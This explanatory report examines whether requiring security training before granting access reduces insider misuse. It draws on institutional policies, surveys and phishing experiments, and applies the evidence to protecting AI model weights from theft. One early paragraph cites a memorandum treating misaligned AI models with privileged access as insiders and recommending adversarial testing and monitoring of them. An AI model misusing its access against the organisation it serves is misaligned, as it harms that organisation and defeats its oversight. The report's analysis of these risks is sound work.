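# Security training as a condition of access: its effect on insider misuse and the case for AI model weights

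## What a training requirement for access is and whom it is meant to stop

A training requirement for access is a rule that people must complete a course on security, privacy or the rules of use before an organisation lets them use a sensitive system. Universities apply such rules to student records and research data, US federal agencies apply them to some of their computer systems, and the security standard for the North American electricity grid includes one. The course is usually online and often ends in a short test. Organisations hope that people who know the rules will make fewer mistakes, and that people who know the penalties will be less inclined to break the rules on purpose. These are separate effects, so evidence that a course prevents mistakes does not show that it prevents theft.

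### Insiders and insider misuse

An insider is an employee or contractor whom an organisation has given access to its systems, premises or information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a slightly wider definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, covering anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That includes former employees, but an access rule can do little about them because it works only on people who still need the organisation to let them in.

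Insider misuse is the use of authorised access in a way the organisation forbids, whether with a harmful motive or none. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that US official definitions of insider risk similarly include harm caused "wittingly or unwittingly". The memorandum also argues that AI models with privileged access are insiders. It recommends adversarial testing and continuous monitoring for them, while the course and the test remain measures for people.

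### Five kinds of insider

Security guidance usually sorts insiders into two or three groups. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) separates malicious, complacent and unintentional acts, while an industry adviser quoted in Security Magazine separates malicious, negligent and compromised insiders. For judging a training requirement, it is more useful to ask what each person knows and wants. A course can supply knowledge and may change what someone expects to happen after a violation, but it has much less effect on a settled intention.

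Some insiders make mistakes. An administrator emails a spreadsheet of student records to the wrong address, or puts a confidential file in a folder that the whole department can open. Such people want to follow the rules but either do not know them or forget them, so a course is meant to teach or remind them.

Others knowingly break rules to get their work done. An analyst who copies data to a personal laptop to finish a task at home may know that the rules forbid it but see them as an obstacle to the work. Repeating the rule wouldn't teach the analyst anything new, but explaining the reason for it might help, and so might providing an approved way to work from home.

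Other people look up records out of curiosity, such as a clerk who searches a database for a neighbour, a former partner or a celebrity. They generally expect nobody to notice. The course might change that expectation by telling them that the system logs every search and that someone reads the logs. In that case, much of the deterrence comes from the monitoring, and the course's role is to make people aware of it.

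The insider who steals or sabotages knows the rule and plans how to evade it, for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of someone else. This person can easily pass a test by giving the correct answers while intending to break the rule. A course could still have a small effect, for instance by making detection seem more likely to someone who has not yet decided whether to act.

Finally, an outsider may work through an insider by deception or coercion. An employee who types a password into a fraudulent page does not know that anything is wrong, and training in recognising such pages addresses that. The Cipher Brief's *A CSO's Guide to Insider Threats* lists the need to protect oneself from harm among the lures that turn trusted staff, along with financial gain and the wish to hurt the employer. An employee under threat already knows that something is wrong, so the useful part of a course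 is probably the part about whom to tell.

People move between these groups, and members of different groups can leave similar traces. If a log shows that a clerk opened a record outside their caseload, the cause could be a typing error, a shortcut, curiosity or the start of a theft. A simple count of violations therefore mixes cases that training could plausibly prevent with cases it could not.

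### How a training gate works

A training gate is a rule that people get and keep access only if their required training is on record. Wayne State University's *Security awareness training standard* contains an example. All employees receive basic security training when they join and updates every month. The standard sets stricter terms for those who use "enterprise systems", which are centrally maintained systems, such as the administrative system Banner, that contain confidential institutional data.

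The university's computing department first assigns online modules to the employee, who must view all of the content and pass the accompanying tests or exercises. Many organisations then ask for an attestation, a signed statement that the employee has read the rules and will follow them. At Wayne State University, this step is part of the access request, not the training standard. *Enterprise applications access management* requires a code of responsibility for security and confidentiality from anyone who wants access to student data in Banner.

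The department then records the completion against the employee's AccessID, which identifies their account. A business affairs officer in the employee's school or department can submit the request for access, and the university may grant it only after the training is complete. The same officers get a yearly report on who in their division has finished. The standard does not specify whether software blocks untrained applicants or a member of staff checks a list. The difference is important because a member of staff in a hurry can skip the check.

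Wayne State employees must retake the current modules at least every 24 months. The standard requires the computing department to keep training records for only 12 months, so in the second year a department that kept them no longer than that could be unable to show that a current user had taken the course. The information security office can approve exceptions, each with a deadline for compliance.

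The last step is suspension, which the Wayne State standard does not explicitly provide for. The University of Virginia provides for it on the high-security network that researchers use to reach sensitive data. The university revokes users' access if they don't complete a special course every calendar year, and they must contact the access office to get it back. The university's *User Provisioning* also requires each researcher to sign an agreement and complete the course before using the network. Ordinary users at Virginia instead get a yearly reminder that they should take a general course.

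### Gates and deadlines

Many policies that appear to require training before access only set a deadline for completing it. Under the University of Arizona's *Information Security Awareness Training Policy* (2019), last reviewed in October 2026, employees with access to university information must finish their training within 30 days of being hired and repeat it every year. A new employee can therefore use the systems for a month without training and still comply. The policy also allows the university to discipline people who do not comply and limit their network access. In *Important Update Regarding Mandatory Information Security Awareness Training* (2025), the university warned that from September 2025 it would disable the accounts of people overdue for the annual course. Some had been overdue for several months, although the policy already allowed the university to restrict their access.

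One document can contain both models. The University of Central Oklahoma's *Information Assurance and Awareness Training Standard* requires local IT managers to confirm that all users have had appropriate training "before allowing them access", but its table of required courses gives staff 30 days after access begins to complete them. A manager could cite the standard for either practice, so anyone studying the effect of such a policy would have to find out what the managers actually did.

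At the strict end, Harvard University's *Regulated Data Services Overview & Resources* sets out the conditions for entering a computing environment for highly regulated research data. Each member of a research team must submit certificates for several courses, including one on insider threats and one on rules of behaviour, before getting access. Project leads and data managers must renew theirs annually. Harvard also requires researchers who want to take data out to have the platform's staff scan it for personal information and then get the data manager's approval. If misuse in that environment were rare, that alone would not show whether the courses or the export checks were responsible.

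### What general rules require

The most influential general text is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. It is a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Three of its controls matter here, and a minor release in August 2025 (5.2.0) did not list them among its changes. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the current text of two of them in *Awareness and Training (AT)*.

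Control AT-2 covers general security and privacy training for all users of a system, including managers, senior executives and contractors. The organisation must provide it "as part of initial training for new users" and at intervals it chooses. That wording does not require users to complete the training before they get access. AT-3 covers training for particular roles, which the organisation must provide "before authorizing access to the system, information, or performing assigned duties". But the organisation decides which roles AT-3 applies to, so an agency can require its system administrators to train before they get access and let everyone else train by a later deadline.

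PL-4 covers rules of behaviour. As FedRAMP's *Planning (PL)* reproduces it, the organisation must obtain a documented acknowledgment from people who need access that they have read, understood and agreed to the rules before it authorises that access. Together, the three controls require every user to sign before getting access, but they require training beforehand only for roles that the organisation has picked out.

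An extension of AT-2 calls for training in recognising and reporting possible signs of an insider threat. The training is mainly for colleagues who might notice those signs, and any effect on a would-be thief would come from their reports.

US health privacy law is looser about timing. eCFR's current *§ 164.530 Administrative requirements* obliges hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to train all members of their workforce on privacy policies, and to train new members "within a reasonable period of time" after they join. The organisation must keep records of the training for six years and apply sanctions to staff who break the rules. The provision does not make access to patient records depend on training, so a hospital could let a new clerk open records on the first morning and train the clerk later without breaching it. The government is also revising a separate health security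 rule, but it has moved the projected date for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

### Why model weights are a special case

AI developers face the same problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The concern is greatest for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Producing their weights takes large amounts of data, expertise and computing power. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

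A thief avoids almost all of that expense. RAND identified only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. When customers use a model over the internet, it runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. A stolen copy runs on someone else's machine and needs no contact with the developer. Its holder can duplicate it, so recovering one copy or arresting the thief does not rule out the existence of others. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had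 leaked irreversibly. It based this count on press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

Staff and contractors who can read or move the weights are insiders under the definition, because the developer has given them access to information that a thief would want. They need not include everyone at an AI company. RAND noted that most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the full weights, and a developer can offer staff interfaces that resist copying. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires, and it reduces the number of people to whom a training requirement would apply. Because frontier weights can take up terabytes, unauthorised copying is also easier to notice or prevent than the theft of a short document.

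The theft of model weights cannot be reversed, which changes how useful each step of a training requirement is. A university that suspends a curious clerk prevents further searches, but an AI developer that suspends an engineer after the weights have been taken prevents little that matters. A 30-day grace period for training would also leave 30 days in which a single copy could do the damage. Stopping the first act of misuse is therefore more important, but that does not make a course any better at stopping it. The same doubt applies to the training rules that some AI developers have of their own for staff with this kind of access.

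### The comparison that would settle the matter

Organisations often assume that training works. The University of Pittsburgh's *Security Awareness Training Operating Standard*, for example, states that people who receive annual training are less likely to respond inappropriately to attempts to steal information, but gives no evidence for this. A high completion rate would not be evidence either, because it only measures the share of people required to take a course who are recorded as having completed it.

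A fair test would compare groups of people with the same jobs, access and monitoring, where only one group had to meet the training requirement. Monitoring must be equal because an organisation that introduces a training rule often tightens its logging at about the same time. The number of reported incidents could be a misleading measure of misuse, since trained staff may report more incidents, including their own, even as actual misuse falls. Counting the people who never finished the course, and so never got access, would also help, because a training requirement can reduce misuse simply by letting fewer people in.

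The result would have to be broken down by kind of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand employees without a gate commit 40 careless violations and 2 thefts in a year, and that a similar thousand with a gate commit 20 careless violations and 2 thefts. Total misuse has fallen by almost half. That is a very good result for a hospital worried about misdirected letters, but the gate has not reduced theft, which matters most to an AI developer worried about one stolen copy of its weights. The evidence therefore needs to show how much less of each kind of misuse there is with the gate than there would be among the same people with the same access and monitoring but no gate.

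## How training could reduce misuse, and what surveys of employees show

A training gate requires people to finish a course before they get access to a system. An organisation could get most of the possible benefits by giving its staff the course without withholding their accounts. The access requirement ensures that everyone who uses the system has finished the course first. It also gives the organisation a complete record of who has passed, and it may discourage some people from asking for access.

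### Six ways a gate could work

The simplest way training could reduce misuse is by teaching people rules they did not know. This should help insiders who make mistakes or are deceived by outsiders. If a training requirement works this way, the errors that the course covers should become less common, while theft should stay the same. A hospital whose course explains how to check an address before sending records should see fewer misdirected emails, but just as many lost laptops if the course never mentions laptops. New staff should improve most, and the effect should shrink as people forget.

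A course may also make punishment seem more likely, especially to curious staff who learn that someone reads the logs. This could also deter some of the people who break rules to get their work done, and a would-be thief who has not yet decided to steal. Unlike teaching, deterrence should work on people who already knew the rule. It would reduce curious searches but not typing errors. The effect should also fade in departments where staff see that violations go unpunished.

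The third mechanism is that training removes an excuse. Employees who have taken the course can no longer tell a manager, or themselves, that nobody explained the rule. Losing this excuse matters most to curious staff and those who take shortcuts, because many of them think of themselves as honest. The effect should be strongest where the rules are unclear without training, for example on whether a nurse may open a relative's record. If training works this way, fewer people in disciplinary interviews would plead ignorance and more would offer some other excuse.

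Training could reduce misuse by reminding people of their own values, without giving them new information or threatening them. For example, a course might ask staff to imagine a stranger reading their medical history. People tempted by curiosity or convenience may then hold back, as may people undecided about stealing. If this works by drawing attention to something people already believe, misuse should fall after the course and then rise again. In that case, a message shown when someone opens a record would work better than a yearly module, and researchers have tried such warnings on hospital staff.

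A training requirement could also reduce misuse by discouraging people from seeking access. A researcher who wanted a database account just in case might not bother if it required two hours of modules. Fewer accounts would mean fewer chances for mistakes and idle searches, and fewer passwords for outsiders to steal. But two hours of training would not deter a committed thief. The number of users would fall, but the rate of misuse among those who remained would not. Least privilege, which limits access to what people need for their work, would produce the same result without a course.

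Finally, the training record supports discipline. A manager who wants to dismiss an employee for browsing records can show when that employee passed the test. The training record could be used against anyone who knowingly breaks a rule, whatever the motive, but only after the violation. A larger share of detected cases would end in a sanction, and fewer people would offend twice. First offences would fall only if colleagues heard about the sanctions and were deterred by them.

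### How a gate could fail or backfire

An employee can complete a course without learning anything by leaving the video running in another window and guessing at the test until they pass. Completion rates count this employee the same as an attentive colleague. A surprise test some weeks later could expose the problem if trained staff scored no better than colleagues still waiting for the course.

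Fatigue is a related problem. Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, interviewed 16 employees of a multinational company and then surveyed 93 people in human resources and accounting at nine organisations. Participants often found their training too generic and repetitive. They favoured quarterly sessions with videos and realistic scenarios over the usual long annual session. The two departments also faced different attacks. Human resources received malware hidden in job applications, while accounting received fraudulent invoices. These answers describe preferences, and a popular course may teach no more than a dull one. They do suggest a limit of any access requirement, which can make people repeat a course without getting them to pay attention.

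Training also takes time. Pfister and colleagues cite earlier work in which awareness programmes lowered productivity or raised stress, because employees had to fit them around their jobs. Someone who already copies files to a personal laptop to meet deadlines will be under more pressure after spending an afternoon on a compulsory module.

The same paper cites the risk of a false sense of security, in which employees do better on tests but still fail in practice. Managers can make a similar mistake. If a department head postpones a review of who can export data because everyone has completed the course, misuse could rise even though the course taught people something. A course can also help a thief directly if it describes the monitoring in enough detail to reveal the gaps.

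### Deterrence theory

Researchers have studied the threat of punishment more than any of the other mechanisms. Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, assumes that people weigh what they would gain from breaking a rule against what they might lose. In this theory, a punishment's effect depends on its severity, certainty and celerity (how soon it follows). *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) explains that certainty in security studies covers both the chance that someone detects the violation and the chance that a sanction then follows. The sanction may be formal, such as dismissal, or informal, such as the loss of colleagues' respect.

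In its simplest form the calculation is:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × cost of the punishment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dismissal would cost a clerk $50,000 and that half of those detected lose their jobs. If the clerk puts the chance of detection at 1%, the expected penalty is $250. If a course convinces the clerk that software checks every search, and the clerk raises that estimate to 40%, the expected penalty rises to $10,000. That is far more than a look at a neighbour's file is worth, but it would not stop someone whom a buyer had offered a million dollars. So even if the theory is right and the course is believable, deterrence should work best on misuse that brings the insider little.

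*Effectiveness of IS Security Countermeasures* (D'Arcy and Hovav, 2004) noted that a 1990 study by Straub had associated deterrent measures, such as written policies and security software, with less misuse, but that research on how such measures affected individual employees had been inconclusive.

The survey most relevant to training came five years later. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) questioned 269 computer users at eight companies. They hypothesised that employees who are aware of policies, training programmes and monitoring see punishment as more certain and more severe, and therefore have less intention to misuse the system. The results suggested that all three practices deter misuse. Perceived severity had more influence than perceived certainty, and the influence of both varied with the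 person's moral standards.

This supports the second mechanism, since the outcome was deliberate misuse and training was one of the practices that seemed to deter it. But the researchers measured how aware employees were of training and did not assign it. Conscientious people probably notice more of what their employer tells them about security, and they are also less inclined to break rules, which alone would produce a correlation between awareness and good intentions.

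### The Taiwanese hospital

Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, give more detail about the size of such effects. Between February and April 2015, they surveyed staff at a large medical centre in Taiwan where about 2,900 employees could open electronic medical records. They gave out 350 questionnaires in departments willing to take part and analysed 303 complete responses. Staff rated, from 1 to 7, statements about the severity and certainty of sanctions, computer monitoring, and their own intention to follow the privacy policy.

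All three beliefs went with a stronger intention to comply. The standardised coefficients were 0.159 for severity, 0.361 for certainty and 0.410 for monitoring. A standardised coefficient is the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation difference in a predictor when the other predictors stay the same. Employees whose belief in the certainty of punishment was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point intention scale. For severity, the difference was only about 0.13 points.

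Certainty mattered less to employees who thought the hospital monitored them closely. This interaction was statistically significant but explained only one more percentage point of the variation. Kuo and colleagues expected severity to matter less to these employees too. But when they split the sample in two, severity correlated more strongly with intention among those who perceived more monitoring (0.590) than among those who perceived less (0.397). They nonetheless called this partial support for their hypothesis.

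D'Arcy and colleagues found that the severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty, while Kuo and colleagues found the opposite and cited a meta-analysis from criminology with the same result, especially for white-collar offences. The wording of the questions may partly explain the difference. One of the hospital survey's items on severity was "My hospital disciplines employees who break EMR privacy rules", which measures whether punishment happens more than how harsh it is. Answers on severity and certainty correlated at 0.71, so the survey could not separate them cleanly.

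The disagreement affects what a training gate should teach. The course should describe the logs and the people who check them if certainty matters more, or the penalties if severity does. Kuo and colleagues recommended telling staff about both in training sessions, but also warned against excessive surveillance, citing studies in which employees who resented monitoring had worse attitudes and less intention to comply.

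Their survey did not test training. The hospital required everyone with access to the records to take courses on subjects such as medical ethics and the protection of personal information, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The 239 respondents in Aurigemma and Mattson (2017) also all belonged to an organisation with an established training programme, in this case a large government one. That study compared employees with and without past experience of punishment.

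### What the pooled studies add

Studies of whether sanctions deter rule-breaking have produced conflicting results. Many found that sanctions were associated with compliance, others found no association, and a few found the reverse. Trang and Brendel combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis to estimate the overall effect and find out why the results differed. Overall, sanctions affected rule-breaking. The effect was stronger in cultures where people readily accept unequal power and in cultures where people dislike uncertainty, so a result from one country may not apply in another.

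Deterrence also predicted behaviour better in malicious contexts, such as software theft or sabotage, than in non-malicious ones. Trang and Brendel had expected this, because sabotage usually takes a decision, while someone who uses the office internet for private purposes may never stop to compare benefits and penalties. The finding is only limited evidence that warnings prevent theft, because the people in these studies are mostly ordinary employees, and many of them are responding to an imagined situation. Their answers show that the thought of punishment puts ordinary people off serious offences. A person with a buyer, a grievance or a foreign employer may weigh the punishment differently, and is unlikely to answer such a survey honestly.

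Wider reviews suggest that deterrence is one of several influences on secure behaviour. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019) drew on 95 empirical papers about compliance with security policies. They sorted 401 explanatory variables into 17 categories, estimated the relative importance of each, and concluded that poorly chosen theory weakened much of this research. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security* reviewed 14 factors from four theories of behaviour and found 11 with a reliable link to secure behaviour. These included the certainty and severity of sanctions, which had weak effects, and a person's attitude, which had a medium effect. A course that only lists penalties would therefore rely on one of the weaker influences.

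### Shortcuts and excuses

Deterrence does even less to explain why people break rules to get their work done. In a doctoral thesis, Guo (2010) surveyed 306 computer users about their intention to break security rules at work. Workgroup norms influenced that intention, both directly and through people's attitudes to rule-breaking. People also viewed breaking a rule more favourably when they expected it to help their job performance. Neither the certainty of sanctions nor the perceived security risk had a significant influence on their attitudes.

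If Guo is right, training one analyst at a time will achieve little in a team where everybody shares passwords to save time. Training the whole team together, or persuading its manager, might do more, since colleagues set the norm. Researchers could test the finding by checking whether, among staff who take the same course, shortcuts persist in the teams where they were common before.

People who break rules for convenience or curiosity often tell themselves why the rule does not apply this time. Criminologists call this neutralisation. Typical excuses are that nobody was harmed, that the work left no choice, or that the employee has done enough good to deserve an exception. *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) brought the idea into security research and tested it alongside fear of sanctions. It found that employees who accepted such excuses were more willing to break security policy.

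Requiring training before access removes only the excuse of not knowing the rule, so the third mechanism is narrower than it first appears. An employee who has just passed the test can still believe that the rule is pointless or that copying one file hurts nobody. A course could address these other excuses directly, for instance by describing what happened to a patient whose record a clerk opened out of curiosity.

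Awareness of the security policy may also reduce moral disengagement, the habit of justifying conduct that would otherwise trouble one's conscience. *Examining employee security violations* surveyed employees at six large multinational organisations in Korea and found that awareness of the policy was central to reducing moral disengagement, and that certain and prompt punishment also helped. The effect could run the other way, however, because employees who already justify breaking a rule have little reason to read the policy.

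*Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2018), another survey in a Taiwanese medical centre, links compliance to habit instead. Among 312 staff, those who followed the privacy policy automatically were more likely to say they would continue. Habits were stronger among people who felt able to comply, saw the policy as useful and had the resources they needed. Repetition builds habits, and an annual course offers little of it, but people get daily practice when a system makes the approved method the easiest one.

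### Korean firms that train more

Surveys of firms avoid one weakness of surveys of employees, because they count incidents instead of measuring intentions. In *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents*, Kweon and colleagues (2021) related the number of security incidents at 7,089 Korean organisations to the hours of training, the number of participants and whether the organisation outsourced the course. More training was associated with fewer incidents.

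Lee and Chai's earlier *An Empirical Study of Relationship between Information Security Investment and Information Security* (2018) used a Korean government survey with the same number of firms, of which 7,086 had answered the questions on spending. Lee and Chai built an index of training expenditure from the share of the IT budget spent on security and the share of the security budget spent on training. Based on their coefficients, a firm one standard deviation higher on the index reported about 25% fewer incidents than a firm otherwise similar on the factors in the model. Firms that regularly tested their systems for vulnerabilities reported about 65% fewer.

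Other results in the same analysis make it hard to interpret these figures as causal effects. Firms with security monitoring reported more than twice as many incidents as similar firms without it. Monitoring is unlikely to cause attacks, so these firms were probably noticing more of them, or had started monitoring after being attacked. Spending on security products was also correlated with more incidents, which Lee and Chai attributed to firms buying products after an incident. They took the correlation for training as a sign that training works, without applying the same caution.

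The way they measured training could produce that correlation by itself. If a firm responds to an attack by buying new software, training becomes a smaller share of its security budget. The firm then appears in the data with many incidents and little training, even if the lack of training caused none of them.

Good management is the other likely explanation. A firm with a capable head of security will probably train its staff, install updates promptly, keep backups and restrict access. It will have fewer incidents for all of those reasons. In Lee and Chai's data, firms that spent more on training were also more likely to have a formal security policy and to test for vulnerabilities. Their model adjusts for those two practices and for firm size, but not for how quickly a firm installs updates or how good its security staff are.

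The counts also depend heavily on a few firms. Only 250 firms, or 3.5%, reported any incident, and one of them reported 1,008, about 40% of the total. Many firms may not know whether they had an incident. In South Korea's 2025 survey of 5,500 companies, 7.5% could not say whether they had suffered a breach, Digital Today reported. A firm that neither trains nor monitors its employees may look safe because it doesn't detect incidents.

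Above all, most of these incidents were not insider misuse. The survey asked about viruses, hacking, attacks that overload a website, spyware, information breaches and other incidents. Training might reduce some of these incidents, because an employee's mistake can let an outsider in. An employee's theft of a database would appear under information breaches, if at all, and the analysis combines all the categories. The Korean results therefore offer weak support for the claim that training prevents mistakes, and almost none for the claim that it deters theft.

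### Limits of asking employees

In the surveys of individuals, each person answers questions about both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, usually on a single occasion. In the Taiwanese deterrence survey, all the scales correlated with one another at between 0.55 and 0.71. Some of this correlation may reflect employees' general attitude to the hospital. A loyal employee is likely to agree that the hospital enforces its rules, that it monitors the records and that good staff comply, while a disgruntled colleague is likely to rate everything lower. The scales would then correlate even if beliefs about punishment had no influence on conduct.

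Everyone in that survey also worked for the same hospital, so differences in their answers about monitoring may reflect their beliefs more than how closely the hospital watched them. Those beliefs are reasonable to study, since deterrence depends on them. But the survey does not show whether a course can change them, how long the change would last or whether behaviour would change as a result.

Stated intentions are a doubtful substitute for behaviour. The hospital's staff rated statements such as "I intend to continue complying with EMR privacy policy in the future", with an average score of 5.51 out of 7. Kuo and colleagues acknowledged that people may have given the answer they thought acceptable, even though the survey was anonymous. This bias is probably worst for the most serious misuse, because a thief has more reason to lie than a clerk who has shared a password.

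Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between studies that used hypothetical scenarios and studies that asked about actual behaviour. This does not settle the objection, because the second group usually relied on employees' own reports of their behaviour. The comparison shows that two kinds of questionnaire give similar results, but neither kind checks the answers against a log. Combining dozens of such studies reduces random error but preserves any bias they share.

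Newer research still has this problem. Pfister and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on awareness programmes and found that about three-quarters of the empirical studies relied on students, simulated settings or convenience samples from single organisations. Their own survey covered nine organisations, but they asked about threats and preferences, not about what people did after training.

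## Field experiments on phishing training

The best experiments on security training are about phishing, a type of fraud in which someone poses as a colleague, a bank or the IT department to get the recipient of a message to click a link, open a file or enter a password. In a phishing simulation, an employer sends its own staff a fake phishing email and records who falls for it, so researchers don't have to rely on what employees say in surveys. These simulations suit experiments because software can send the same email to thousands of people, choose at random which of them get training, and log every click.

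Phishing experiments test whether training helps insiders avoid being deceived by outsiders, because someone who clicks on a simulated email has usually made an honest mistake. They provide no evidence on whether training deters snooping or theft. Researchers cannot study theft with similar experiments, because few employees steal and those who do hide it.

### The San Diego hospital trial

One of the largest trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a US medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses how 19,789 employees responded to eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. The rounds used ten different emails, and clicking the link in an email counted as a failure.

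The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. The control group got no training and saw only an error page if they clicked. In the other four groups, a click led to a training page, a method called embedded training. Each group's page gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for, presented as either a text to read or a set of questions to answer. Because assignment was random, a difference in later clicks between the groups is good evidence that the training caused it.

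The training had a small effect. The odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the training groups than in the control group, and the average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. Averaged over the ten emails, that means about 120 clicks per thousand recipients instead of 138, which would hardly matter to an attacker who needs one password.

This average includes many people who never saw a training page, since only those who clicked were sent to one. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. A lesson that people follow could therefore have a larger effect.

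Some of the results support this. Among employees who received the interactive question-and-answer training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had not. But the hospital did not choose at random who finished, and careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to check a link. Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness were the whole explanation, finishing the text version should have brought the same advantage, and it did not. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the interactive version took more effort to finish, so those who finished it may have been unusually careful.

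The hospital also requires all staff to take a yearly online course, much of it about phishing. This is closer to what a training gate would require, but the comparison was not randomised. Everyone had to take the course, so Ho and colleagues compared employees by how long ago they had completed it. Because staff had joined at different times of year, each simulation reached some who had finished the course within the past month and others who had finished it almost a year before. On average, about 16% were overdue to take it.

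The time since people took the course had no significant relation to whether they clicked. The odds of failing were 0.2% lower for each additional 30 days, whereas we would expect them to rise if the course protected people and then wore off. This comparison would miss a benefit that never fades, such as something people learn from their first course and remember for years. It is therefore stronger evidence against repeating the course every year than against requiring it once.

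### Training pages, reminders and warnings

An earlier trial had found that a training page could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. A randomly chosen half saw a training page, which they could read or ignore, if they fell for an email, for instance by entering a password. The other half saw no training page. The half with training clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks in the other half, and took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password.

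A questionnaire at the end of the study suggested a reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

The same trial tested warnings displayed above the suspicious emails. Staff who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer than the 3,964 clicks in a group of about the same size without warnings. The trial's training page did not reduce clicks. The benefit of the warnings would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the company put them only on its simulated emails, and staff may have learned to recognise them as the sign of a test.

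In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) then tested which part of embedded training works. They randomly assigned 4,554 employees of a Swiss company to nine groups and sent everyone three simulated emails over about six weeks in 2021. One group saw a training page after entering a password. Another got no training page but was sent an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would lead to a compulsory course. People in the control group never learned that they had failed.

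The group with the training page and the group with the warning email were both significantly better than the control group at avoiding dangerous actions, with no significant difference between them. The warned group clicked on fewer links than the trained one. Very few people fell for all three simulations. Among those who fell for at least one, ten people (7.9%) in the control group did so, compared with one (0.7%) in the training group and two (1.5%) in the warning group.

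Lain and colleagues concluded that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat, not by teaching them anything. Their interviews with 25 participants support this. Almost none of those who had seen the training page had read it, often because they were short of time, and the few who had said they already knew what it contained. They had fallen for the emails because they were working through a full inbox and not paying attention.

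The experiment does not fully prove that the reminder was responsible, because each reminder came with either a training page or a threat. An email copied to the employee's manager might work through deterrence instead. Either way, the lesson added no measurable benefit, which is a problem for a rule that mainly requires people to complete one.

### A compulsory course compared with no course

Unlike these trials, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) randomly compared a compulsory course with no course. A US-based financial technology firm assigned employees to three groups at random and checked that they completed the training. Of the 12,511 employees in the analysis, 6,023 watched video lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 also did interactive exercises, and a control group of 462 took the course only after the study. Each person received one simulated phishing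 email within three months of the course.

Training made no significant difference to the click rate, which was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones. Trained employees reported the email to the security team slightly more often (9.7% compared with 8.9%), but this difference was not significant either.

The control group was small because the firm had to train most of its staff to comply with regulations. A standard calculation from the published figures puts the true effect between about 2 percentage points fewer clicks and 3.5 points more. The trial therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it does not rule out a reduction as small as the one at the San Diego hospital.

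It also does not settle whether training helps with the most convincing emails. The effect of training was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis described this overall pattern as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But part of the difference arose because trained employees seemed to click on easy emails more often than untrained ones did, so it does not show how much training reduced clicks on hard emails.

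Like staff given a grace period to complete training, the untrained employees in this trial kept working without having taken the current course. They clicked on phishing links no more often than their trained colleagues. However, many had probably taken the course in earlier years, so the result may not apply to people who have never been trained.

### New staff who had to pass a test

Only one of these studies took place at an organisation that required training for access. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by the same European group throughout 2024. New employees had to take an online course and answer at least eight of ten multiple-choice questions correctly to get access to internal systems. They had to renew this certification every year. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email also had to complete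 a short corrective course before returning to normal work.

The results look much better than those of the randomised trials. In January, before that year's compulsory training, 8.5% of the simulated emails succeeded, compared with an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Tóth and colleagues attributed the decline to regular simulations combined with compulsory training and immediate feedback.

But the study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the decline was due to training. The companies used 31 different emails, with success rates ranging from 0% to 36%. More than a third of recipients fell for a fake notification from a project management tool, and nobody fell for a fake parcel notice. If the emails later in the year happened to be less convincing, clicks would have fallen without any training. Staff might also have become more cautious simply because they knew about the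 tests.

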